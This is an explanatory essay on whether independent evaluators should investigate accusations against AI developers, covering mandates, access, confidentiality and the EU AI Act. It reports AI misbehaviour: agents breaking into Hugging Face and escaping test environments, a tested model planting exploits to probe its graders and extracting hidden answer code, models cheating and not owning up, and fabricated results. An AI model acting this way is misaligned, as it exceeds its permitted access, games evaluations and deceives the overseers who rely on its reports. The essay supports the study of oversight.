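# Which accusations against AI developers should independent evaluators investigate?

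## What evaluators do and what kinds of accusation reach them

A third-party evaluator is a body outside an AI developer that tests the developer's systems or examines its safety practices. The developer is whichever company or state body trains the system. Some evaluators are nonprofits, some are companies and some are government institutes. For most of their short history they tested new models around the time of release and published what those models could do. In 2026 some of them also began to examine events inside the companies, most visibly after July, when AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. (An agent is a model that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.)

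An evaluator that investigates events will eventually encounter accusations, which are claims by an identifiable party that a developer has done, built or concealed something it should not have. Rivals, legislators and governments all make them. Whether evaluators should investigate these accusations depends on what evaluators do now and what the accuser is asking someone to find out.

### Who the evaluators are

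METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It studies advanced AI agents to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them, and it works with developers on evaluations, incident investigations and other published assessments. Donations pay for nearly all of its work. METR takes no money from AI companies, though it makes heavy use of free access to their models. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen METR model evaluations since March 2023 and marks twelve as partnerships with the developer. The other three were done without any company's involvement and covered the Chinese model families DeepSeek and Qwen.

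Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models scheme, that is, pursue their own aims while hiding them from the people in charge. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI names Apollo's report on OpenAI's o1 model among the outside work it reviewed before publication. Apollo's staff also write for policymakers. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts loss-of-control scenarios by how severely they affect people and how hard the harm is to interrupt.

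Two government institutes do similar work. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave five leading models a set of cyber tasks to see whether they would break the rules. Every one of them did, and most did not own up when questioned, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). The British institute's American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and recently changed its name from CAISI to CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also assesses the systems of "adversary" states, including for possible backdoors, which are hidden functions that an attacker can trigger. Its budget is $10 million a year,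 about an eighth of the British institute's, and by November 2026 it had stopped publishing its research, as Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

### What an ordinary evaluation consists of

An evaluation usually starts from a particular danger. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it was concerned that the model might automate AI research, and that it might copy itself and operate beyond anyone's control. The developer then provides access, the evaluator runs the model on tasks and scores the results, and someone has to judge what the scores mean for that danger.

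In June, METR (2026) published its test of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test shows how much can go wrong between the scoring and the judgement. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version of it, access to the model's raw chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before answering), and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR ran the model on a suite of software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

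The model cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests that would grade it, and in another it extracted concealed source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate then depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
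|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | above 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR regarded none of these figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded, relying partly on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. That conclusion may well have been right. But the highest estimate was more than twenty times the lowest, even though the developer was cooperating and nobody was accusing it of anything.

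OpenAI's communications and legal team then reviewed and approved the text. METR reported that it changed none of its conclusions because of this review, but told readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight. METR had been similarly cautious about its first tests for Anthropic and OpenAI, which it described as informal pilots in an earlier statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*.

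To test for chemical danger, the data company Scale AI worked with the US centre to build DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Scale ran about 30 leading models on it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that accuracy was roughly 50% in general and about 67% for the best models, and that models tended to answer even when they had recognised a question as potentially dual-use. Scale's researchers wanted to measure "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows, but question sets measure it only indirectly. OpenAI has therefore also asked specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a version of its models that refuses nothing, and to score how useful the help would be to a novice and to an expert.

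Some evaluators run no tests and instead review the developer's methods, or its reasoning from test results to a claim of safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, calls this confirmation in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) and counts it as one of three functions of outside assessment. The others are robustness, where outsiders apply their own methods, and supplementation, where they provide expertise or capacity the developer lacks. The Forum's account does not cover broader auditing or regulatory compliance. In all three functions the evaluator starts from something the developer has claimed or wants to know, whereas an accusation comes from someone else, and the developer may have strong reasons not to want it investigated.

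### Measurement, fact-finding, attribution and adjudication

People who call for an "investigation" of an AI company may want any of four things, which differ in what evidence they need and who has standing to do them.

Measurement means testing what a system can do or tends to do. The evaluator needs a sound test and enough access to the system to bring out its abilities. Another evaluator with the same access can repeat the test.

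Fact-finding establishes what happened or what exists, without assigning blame. It requires logs, documents and interviews, most of which the developer controls. In the autumn of 2026, METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff to learn whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year before. METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is a finding of fact, though a hostile reader could easily present it as an accusation. It doesn't identify anyone who chose to understate the acceleration or establish whether Anthropic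 broke a rule.

Attribution means naming who was responsible for an established fact. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, examined the attack in August 2026. Which people or decisions at OpenAI were responsible is a separate question. Senator Josh Hawley pressed it when he sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and the company's response, as IAPP reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). Attribution requires evidence about what people knew and what they could have prevented, which testing a model can't provide.

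Adjudication is deciding whether someone broke a rule and, if so, what the consequence should be. It requires an authoritative reading of the rule, a standard of proof, a hearing for the accused and some power to impose a consequence. Courts and many regulators have these, but METR and Apollo do not, and the US centre's published tasks do not include punishing anyone.

In practice, the boundaries are not firm. If an evaluator reports just that safeguards were off on a certain date, but only one team could switch them off, readers will conclude that this team did it.

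### Five kinds of accusation

The simplest kind of accusation is that a model has a dangerous capability. For example, a government department might claim that a model anyone can download will guide a novice through synthesizing a nerve agent. Evaluators are in a good position to check this because they can get the model without the developer's consent.

Other accusers allege that a developer has concealed an incident. In September 2026 a US senator asked OpenAI for a list of every case in which its agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation. The letter (Capitol Releases, 2026) cites an OpenAI employee's remark that outsiders saw one big warning shot while inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while". According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases of misbehaviour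 by the big developers' agents, including escapes from test environments, fabricated results and actions that users had not wanted. These cases make the suspicion of concealment plausible, though incidents that a company has not disclosed are harder to count.

An accuser may also allege a covert programme, meaning AI development or use that a developer or state conceals from those entitled to know of it. The definition is limited to those entitled to know because secrecy towards the public is normal in this industry. METR's work at Anthropic turned up three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them by codenames that Anthropic itself had supplied. The case would be quite different if the law had required a developer to tell its regulator about such models and the developer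 had not done so.

Another kind of accusation is that a developer broke a commitment or a law. Anthropic's published policy ties its safeguards to thresholds, including one for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote, after reading her colleagues' report, that this threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Crossing a threshold does not in itself break a commitment, so an accuser would also have to claim that Anthropic then failed to do what its policy requires. Cotra does not claim this in the quoted remark.

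The remaining kind of accusation concerns misconduct towards a competitor or another state. Ruiz reported in *Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence"* on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had made such an accusation against the Chinese developer Moonshot. American and Chinese companies have a running dispute over distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. A state would typically allege that a foreign model contains a backdoor. In such cases the accuser usually stands to gain if others believe the charge. The charge may still be true, but the accused can easily respond by pointing to the accuser's motive.

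### The example of company X

Real accusations tend to mix these kinds. For example, a rival might say that company X is secretly training a model able to help design pathogens and is hiding it from its regulator. This alleges a dangerous capability, a covert programme and, if X owed the regulator a report, a breach of law, and it raises at least five questions.

| Question | Task | What an answer would draw on |
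|---|---|---|
| Does the training run exist? | Fact-finding | Computing records, internal documents, interviews with staff |
| What can the model do? | Measurement | Tests of the model itself, with and without safeguards |
| Who knew? | Fact-finding, then attribution | Messages, approvals, lines of responsibility |
| Did X break a law? | Adjudication | The reporting rule, the established facts, X's defence |
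| Why does the rival say so? | Fact-finding about the accuser; attribution if the charge is an invention | The rival's sources, its commercial interest, the timing |

Evaluators must establish that a model exists and get access to it before they can measure it. X could hand over a weaker version from earlier in training, so the measurement also depends on fact-finding to confirm that the model being tested is the one the rival means. The result may change from month to month while training continues.

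"Who knew?" covers two questions. One is whether a safety report reached the chief executive's inbox, which evaluators can check against records. The other is whether the chief executive is responsible for hiding the run from the regulator. That is a question of attribution, and X's engineers may honestly have believed that somebody else had filed the notice. The answer to the legal question doesn't necessarily follow from the answers to the others. X may have trained a dangerous model in secret without breaking the law, because the reporting duty did not cover runs of that size. It may also have broken the law by failing to report a run that produced a harmless model.

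The rival's motives affect how much weight the charge deserves before anyone has investigated, but not whether the run exists. A rival that relies on a former employee of X gives an investigator more to work with than one that infers the programme from job advertisements.

People take three positions on what an evaluator should do with a rival's accusation. Some think evaluators should measure what AI systems can do and leave accusations to regulators and courts. Others want evaluators to establish the technical facts behind an accusation but not say who is to blame. A third group wants a body with the power to investigate accusations, including those about covert programmes, whether or not the accused developer agrees.

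## How an evaluator's mandate is written

An evaluator can investigate an accusation only as far as its mandate allows. A mandate is the contract, law or instruction that sets out what an evaluator may examine, at whose request, with what access, and to whom it reports. An evaluator willing to investigate the rival's charge against company X may still have to decline because its contract covers one named model and the charge concerns another. Most mandates don't mention accusations, so whether an evaluator can investigate one depends on ordinary clauses about scope, confidentiality and money. Changing a few words in those clauses can permit an investigation or rule it out.

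### Who can start an examination, and what it covers

If X's contract allows examinations "at the developer's request", the rival's accusation has no effect until X decides that an examination would help X. X is most likely to decide this when it is innocent, or when it expects the evaluator to find nothing. If the contract leaves the timing to the evaluator, the rival can send its evidence to the evaluator, which can judge whether it deserves attention. A law could go further and require the evaluator to respond to any reasoned complaint from an employee, a customer or a competitor. This would bring in more true accusations, but also more nuisance ones that someone would have to filter out.

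An evaluator that visits every six months doesn't need an accuser. It can use a routine visit to check something a former employee has told it, without announcing that it is investigating an accusation. But X could finish its secret training run and delete the model between two visits.

The next clause defines what will be examined, usually a named model. OpenAI said in November 2025 that by default it gives outside assessors models it intends to release or put into production, and that it provides deeper access when an evaluation requires it. A charge about a model that OpenAI never meant to release would fall outside that default. In X's case, a contract for "the model X-4" would exclude the secret run, whereas one for "every model X has trained above a given amount of computing power" would include it and let the evaluator check whether X's list of its models was complete.

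A mandate that covers the right model may still limit the evaluator to one question about it. METR assessed whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR said its summary did not assess the model's alignment, meaning whether the model keeps to the goals and limits its developer intended. The summary therefore can't be used to confirm or refute an accusation that Anthropic released a deceptive model.

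The wording of the question also determines which of the four tasks the evaluator performs. The evaluator is fact-finding if a regulator asks it to list X's training runs above the reporting threshold and the date X reported each one. If the regulator instead asks it to determine whether X complied with its reporting duty, the same people with the same records are adjudicating, and most evaluators have no procedure for that.

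### Access and the standard of proof

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. These exclusions all have ordinary reasons, but they would still prevent evaluators from investigating certain accusations. If someone alleged that Anthropic had ignored a customer's misuse of Claude, much of the evidence would be customer data. Investigating who knew about an incident often leads to messages with the company's lawyers. Without seeing the architecture, an evaluator could hardly settle a charge that one developer had copied another's design.

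Developers have also considered tighter conditions because they worry that evaluators who work inside the company might carry secrets to rivals. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, one person familiar with the talks said that company employees might observe the evaluators as they work, and that an evaluator embedded at one developer might be barred from working at another at the same time. Being observed would discourage staff from volunteering anything awkward. The bar on working at two developers would seriously hinder the investigation of a distillation dispute, where an investigator would want to compare one company's usage records with the other company's training data. METR, by contrast, has proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private.

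A mandate should also set two standards of proof, one for how sure the evaluator must be to open an examination and one for how sure it must be to publish a finding. An evaluator might need only reasonable grounds for suspicion before it asks to see X's computing records, but strong documentary evidence before it reports that a secret run took place. If a mandate requires strong evidence at both points, the evaluator will almost never examine accusations of concealment, because the accused holds the evidence the accuser would need.

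Rules about sources can have the same effect. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi, quotes Apollo Research's November 2026 agreement with OpenAI. Under that agreement, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can therefore use an employee's accusation to decide what to investigate, but not as the only support for a published finding. This is a sensible protection against office gossip, but if Apollo has only the employee's word, OpenAI decides whether readers learn of the accusation. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI declined to attest.

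### Redaction, publication and payment

If the evaluator examines the secret run and finds that the rival was right, whether anyone outside X learns this depends on the confidentiality clause. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers, and one agreement requires the tester to submit any publication for written approval. The definition of confidential information covers unreleased models and their outputs, the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement. A tester bound by these terms could not confirm an accusation about an unreleased model without OpenAI's consent, and it would have trouble explaining its silence.

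Another excerpt lists exceptions. The evaluator may publish results from a version that OpenAI has made generally available. Most confidential information loses its protection two years after disclosure, but trade secrets stay protected. The evaluator may also disclose what a law or court order requires, if it tries to limit the disclosure and lets OpenAI take part in the proceeding. A court could therefore obtain material that the evaluator was not free to volunteer, so an accuser who could not get material from the evaluator might do better with a lawsuit. A clause that let the evaluator report suspected lawbreaking to a regulator would remove the need for a lawsuit.

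Anthropic has divided its evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may still redact. METR is in the top tier, with access like an employee's and similar rights to publish. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's own practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material.

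The right to question a redaction probably matters more in a disputed case than in a routine test. A company can usually remove the details of a training method from a capability report without changing the conclusion. But when an evaluator investigates whether a company has an undisclosed model, the model's existence may be both confidential and the entire finding. If it were redacted without notice, readers would think the evaluator had found nothing.

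A mandate must also name who receives the findings. If the report goes only to X's management, the rival never learns the outcome and can go on repeating the charge. If it goes to a regulator, the regulator has the power to act on it, but the public may have to trust the regulator's account. Publication informs everyone, including competitors who want to know what X is training. Some mandates call for a full report to the regulator and a shorter one for the public.

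Critics look first at the payment clause. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, some of whom decline, and says that no payment depends on the results. Such a rule protects against the company under examination using payment to influence a finding. When the accuser is a competitor, the evaluator also needs protection from financial influence by the accuser.

AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions that an association called the AI Evaluator Forum wrote for its field, only partly addresses competitors' influence over evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that it forbids the developer under evaluation to control the evaluator but does not expressly forbid a competitor to do so. The evaluator must only disclose any stake that a competitor holds. His example is Goodfire, which received investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and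 was chosen by OpenAI as an embedded assessor in November 2026. As he acknowledges, the public announcements do not indicate whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, so the example shows a gap in the rules but is not evidence of a biased assessment. He contrasts AEF-1 with the policy of two American heart associations, which lets an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. An evaluator that investigated accusations from a developer's rivals would need a rule at least that strict.

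### Voluntary agreements

Most evaluators negotiate their mandates with the developers they examine. The most instructive case is a pilot that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the pilot, which covered the risk that AI agents inside these companies might run without human knowledge or permission.

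The pilot went through several steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, along with non-public information about the model's abilities, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
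4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication, as a notice and not as a request for approval. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information after they commented.

The companies thus controlled the release of their own evidence but had no right to approve the report. METR used to have to submit some evaluations for approval, and it considered the new terms a meaningful improvement. Not all of its later work had the same independence, since OpenAI's staff reviewed and approved the text of METR's GPT-5.6 Sol test in June.

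The scope was also unusually helpful to anyone wanting to make an accusation. METR was assessing companies rather than particular models, and it planned to repeat the assessments periodically, whether or not a release was imminent. Such a mandate could easily cover a model the public had never heard of.

Other terms would have made the evaluation a poor way to handle an accusation. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information. If X had been a participant and its rival had made the accusation public halfway through, X could have withdrawn without readers of the final report learning that it had taken part. Companies could also redact or anonymise information that concerned them, and METR noted this explicitly only where it thought the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company might therefore have removed evidence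 for an unrelated accusation, such as copying a rival's model, without the report mentioning it.

METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had influenced the design of the pilot and some of these decisions. These compromises are tolerable in a study of risk across an industry. But an accuser typically alleges that one company behaved worse than it should have, and METR had an incentive to leave out claims of this sort.

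After the summer's incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control, and by 8 October Anthropic's position had apparently softened. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. On 15 October it announced the terms for METR, which included no veto. A clause that determines whether an accusation can ever be confirmed in public seems to have changed substantially in under two weeks, and the companies could presumably change it back when the agreements come up for renewal.

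On 18 September, Anthropic appointed its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the tasks as testing models and their safeguards, trying to make the models misbehave, and assessing alignment. Anthropic expected embedded evaluators to watch models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. They could also report incidents and verify that the company "is keeping its safety commitments".

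That description is broad enough to cover most accusations someone might make against company X, including that it broke a promise. But Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. It has since reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by evaluators that are new to it, which presumably includes Faculty. An evaluator that can look at almost everything but publish only with approval would be much less useful to a senator who suspected Anthropic of hiding something than to Anthropic's management.

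On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter. They asked that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent", as AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports. At a minimum, leading AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, and the evaluators should have no other significant business with those companies and accept no reward that depends on their findings. The researchers also called for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The number of signatories later passed 200.

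Accenture has difficulty meeting the condition on commercial business. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture, which would train about 30,000 Accenture staff to work with Claude. Accenture had therefore been building a practice around Claude for nine months before the agreement to evaluate it. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. None of this shows that Faculty's staff would bias a result, but the conflict of interest would be greatest if they had to investigate a serious charge against Anthropic, because confirming it could damage a service that their colleagues sell.

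Anthropic accepts that in the long run the funding should come from pooled or government sources. It also says that it will use other evaluators and that Accenture will work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned even METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, although METR refuses company money. Refusing the developer's money evidently doesn't settle doubts about independence, and if an evaluator with such ties cleared Anthropic of a rival's accusation, critics would probably raise those ties again.

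The broadest voluntary commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. They also pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The Accord does not specify how such reviews should work, so a company could keep its pledge with an agreement like SecureBio's, METR's or Accenture's, which differ on nearly every clause that matters to an accuser. Trump has called the Accord "morally binding", so a rival or a regulator can quote it but cannot use it to start an examination.

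### Government remits

A government institute does not need the developer's approval to publish. Its mandate comes from the government, whose priorities determine which accusations the institute will take seriously.

NIST lists six duties in the American centre's remit. The centre tests American systems by agreement and checks adversaries' systems for backdoors and malign foreign influence. It is industry's main point of contact in government, helps to write guidelines and voluntary standards, and coordinates with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies. It also assesses the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. It represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and works towards American dominance of international standards. The US Department of Commerce described this last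 duty in nearly the same words when the centre had its earlier name, but with "AI" where the current text has "SI", for super intelligence.

An official who suspected that a Chinese model contained a backdoor could refer the suspicion directly to the centre, because one of its duties describes that concern in almost the same words. The centre has assessed models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and in 2026 it completed an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released for anyone to download. It did not need either company's agreement to obtain the models.

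An accusation that an American developer hid an escape by its AI agents does not fit any of the six duties as closely. The centre could test the model under a voluntary agreement, but in that work it is supposed to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". It has no stated duty to examine incidents or check whether companies keep their commitments, and nobody outside government has a right to demand an examination.

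The remit could also give the centre conflicting roles. If a European regulator accused an American company of concealing a dangerous model, the centre would be a natural source of technical expertise. But the centre also has a duty to defend American technology against foreign regulation it considers excessive, so even an accurate finding in the company's favour would look partisan to European officials.

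The remit is an instruction within the executive branch, so officials can alter parts of it quickly. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The move would change who receives the findings first without amending the published duties. It would also bring the centre closer to the people who decide how to respond to an accusation against a foreign company.

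The centre is only part of the American system. In June 2026, Trump's Executive Order 14409 directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, reports that the White House intends to keep the framework secret and that the order requires no public disclosure of how the group assesses models. An accusation might well influence these reviews. For example, a rival could warn an official, who could ask for a longer review. The accused company might not know this had happened, and the accuser could not find out what became of the warning.

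De Mooy accepts that governments have good reason to review such models before release, but she objects to unlimited discretion. She points to export controls, where the government published technical thresholds but kept its assessment methods classified. A similar rule could state what kind of evidence about a model triggers a review without revealing how reviewers test the model. Companies would then know when an outside allegation could count against them.

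### Statutes

A statute can give an accuser a right to complain and require the accused to cooperate. The European Union's AI Act does some of both for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies often build into their products.

Under Article 89, a "downstream provider" may lodge a complaint that the developer of such a model has infringed the Act. A downstream provider is a company that builds an AI model into its own system. The complaint must describe the facts, identify the provisions concerned and explain why the complainant believes the developer broke them. These requirements exclude rumours without supporting details. The article also excludes many of the most likely accusers, because it gives no right to complain to competitors that do not build on the model or to the developer's own employees.

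Article 90 provides another route by allowing a panel of independent scientific experts to send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The panel may do this when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for classification as a systemic risk, which brings additional duties. The article does not restrict where the panel's suspicion comes from, so a competitor or an employee could bring evidence to the experts, who would have to find it convincing enough to issue an alert in their own names.

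After receiving a complaint or an alert, the Commission can request documents and information from the developer under Article 91. If these are not enough to assess compliance, the AI Office may evaluate the model under Article 92. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

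Under these provisions, the experts measure and help to establish facts, and the Commission decides whether the developer broke the law. Voluntary agreements rarely divide the work this way. The experts must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and an evaluator with Accenture's ties to Anthropic would struggle to meet that condition. It is still unsettled what independence should require in practice. The AI Office has held a workshop on this question, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports the results.

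The Act has limits in handling accusations of secrecy. A complaint can lead the AI Office to open an evaluation, but nothing in Article 89 or Article 90 obliges it to do so. The Act also excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, as well as AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Company X could argue that its secret run was only research, and a state with a covert military programme would have an even stronger case for exemption. The law is therefore strongest when the model is already on sale and the dispute is about whether its developer met its obligations.

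American legislators have mostly approached the subject through audits. Under the 2025 text of California's SB 813, the state's attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models, and these bodies could withdraw a certificate. Certification would help a developer defend itself in court against claims for harm. An accusation might lead a body to reconsider a certificate, depending on its procedures. The 2025 text of AB 1405, another California bill, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and allowed people to report an auditor's misconduct. Someone could have reported an auditor for covering up for a developer, but could not have used this procedure to accuse the developer itself.

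De Mooy notes that the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a bill in Congress, would require independent audits and security testing of the most advanced systems. Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would have the Commerce Department notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it receives a report of a serious incident. If only developers could file these reports, the bill would do little about an incident that a developer was determined to hide. Allowing employees and outside researchers to file them too would mean an accusation could reach Congress even if the developer had said nothing.

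### The mandates side by side

The EU's law is the only mandate in force that gives outside accusers a formal right to complain, but the AI Office may decline to act on a complaint.

| Clause | METR's Frontier Risk Report | Accenture at Anthropic | NIST centre | EU AI Act, Articles 89 to 92 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start an examination | METR and the companies, by agreement | Anthropic and Accenture, by agreement | Government; developers by agreement | AI Office, with or without a complaint or alert | Each company that signed |
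| What may be examined | Internal AI agents and the company's controls on them | Models, safeguards, safety commitments | American and foreign AI systems | General-purpose models | Safety practices |
| Which questions | Could agents run without human knowledge or permission? | Capabilities, alignment, whether Anthropic keeps its commitments | Capabilities, vulnerabilities, backdoors, foreign influence, competition | Compliance with the Act; systemic risk | Left open |
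| Access | Internal models, raw chain of thought, non-public information | Comparable to an employee's; details unsettled | By agreement, or by download for open models | Documents, model access and source code, on legal demand | Left open |
| Standard of proof | METR's judgement | Unsettled | Focus on "demonstrable" risks | Reasoned complaint, or reason to suspect, for a start | Left open |
| Who may redact | Each company, for its own non-public information | Anthropic, which can approve reports by new evaluators | Government | Commission, with a duty to protect trade secrets | Left open |
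| Who receives the findings | Each company privately, then the public | Unsettled | Government; the public in some cases | AI Office and Commission | Left open |
| Who pays | METR, from donations | Anthropic | US government | Public funds | Left open |
| Can an accusation set it off? | No | No published route | No right to demand it, but charges against foreign models fit the remit | Yes, through a downstream provider's complaint or the panel's alert | No |

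## The case for measuring only and leaving accusations to regulators and courts

Most evaluators' mandates give accusers no way to start an examination, and there is a serious case for keeping them that way. On this view, an evaluator should test what AI systems can do, publish the results, and send anyone with an accusation to a regulator or a court. If company X's rival accused it of having a secret pathogen model, the evaluator would offer to test any model it could obtain, and would leave the authorities to find out whether X had hidden something and who knew.

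Supporters of this view can argue that evaluators employ few experts and lack certain legal powers, and that rivals could easily abuse a complaints procedure. They can also cite the way evaluators get access, and METR, which once described its own role in similarly modest terms.

### METR's clarification of its role

On 30 May 2024, Beth Barnes, METR's founder, posted a clarification because some people believed that METR audited AI companies or planned to. METR had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release. Barnes wrote that nobody should consider this work an audit of either model, and that it had not provided meaningful oversight.

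Her reasons were mostly practical. METR had worked under confidentiality agreements, so it had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody formally expected its results to influence a release decision. METR also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. When it tested GPT-4, its staff still belonged to another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. OpenAI gave them several early versions of the model but not the one it released, and they could not fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks). The released version could take in longer texts and was better at some kinds of problem-solving, and OpenAI acknowledged that both changes were relevant to the abilities the testers had been looking for.

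Barnes also said that METR most wanted to develop the science of evaluation, which did not require it to be an auditor. It hoped to write test protocols that a government, a developer's own staff or another evaluator could use. This is probably still the most convincing part of the clarification, because if METR designs tests for the whole field, it needs every developer to trust them, and a developer that METR has investigated may not.

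But Barnes did not oppose auditing in principle. She wrote that METR was interested in formal evaluations, and that whether it did more would depend on factors such as government rules, companies' willingness to give access, and its own success in hiring. Some of these conditions have since changed. In 2026 METR assessed four developers' internal use of AI agents, examined the Hugging Face attack and studied Anthropic's internal data. In November OpenAI announced an agreement under which METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding success. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, outside assessors can, if their evaluation requires it, receive source code, training data and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. METR has also called for independent investigations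 of serious incidents. Arguments for measurement alone therefore now need to hold even when an evaluator has good access.

### Access depends on consent

Evaluators such as METR and Apollo can't force a developer to give them access. A developer does so because it expects something in return, such as useful findings, public credibility or a way to keep its pledge under the White House Accord. If the evaluator also investigated accusations, the developer would have to weigh these benefits against the risk that something its staff said would support a rival's accusation. It might tell staff to say less, insist on a narrower contract next time or choose another evaluator. The evaluator would then have less evidence for both the investigation and its ordinary tests, and the public could know less about dangerous capabilities than before.

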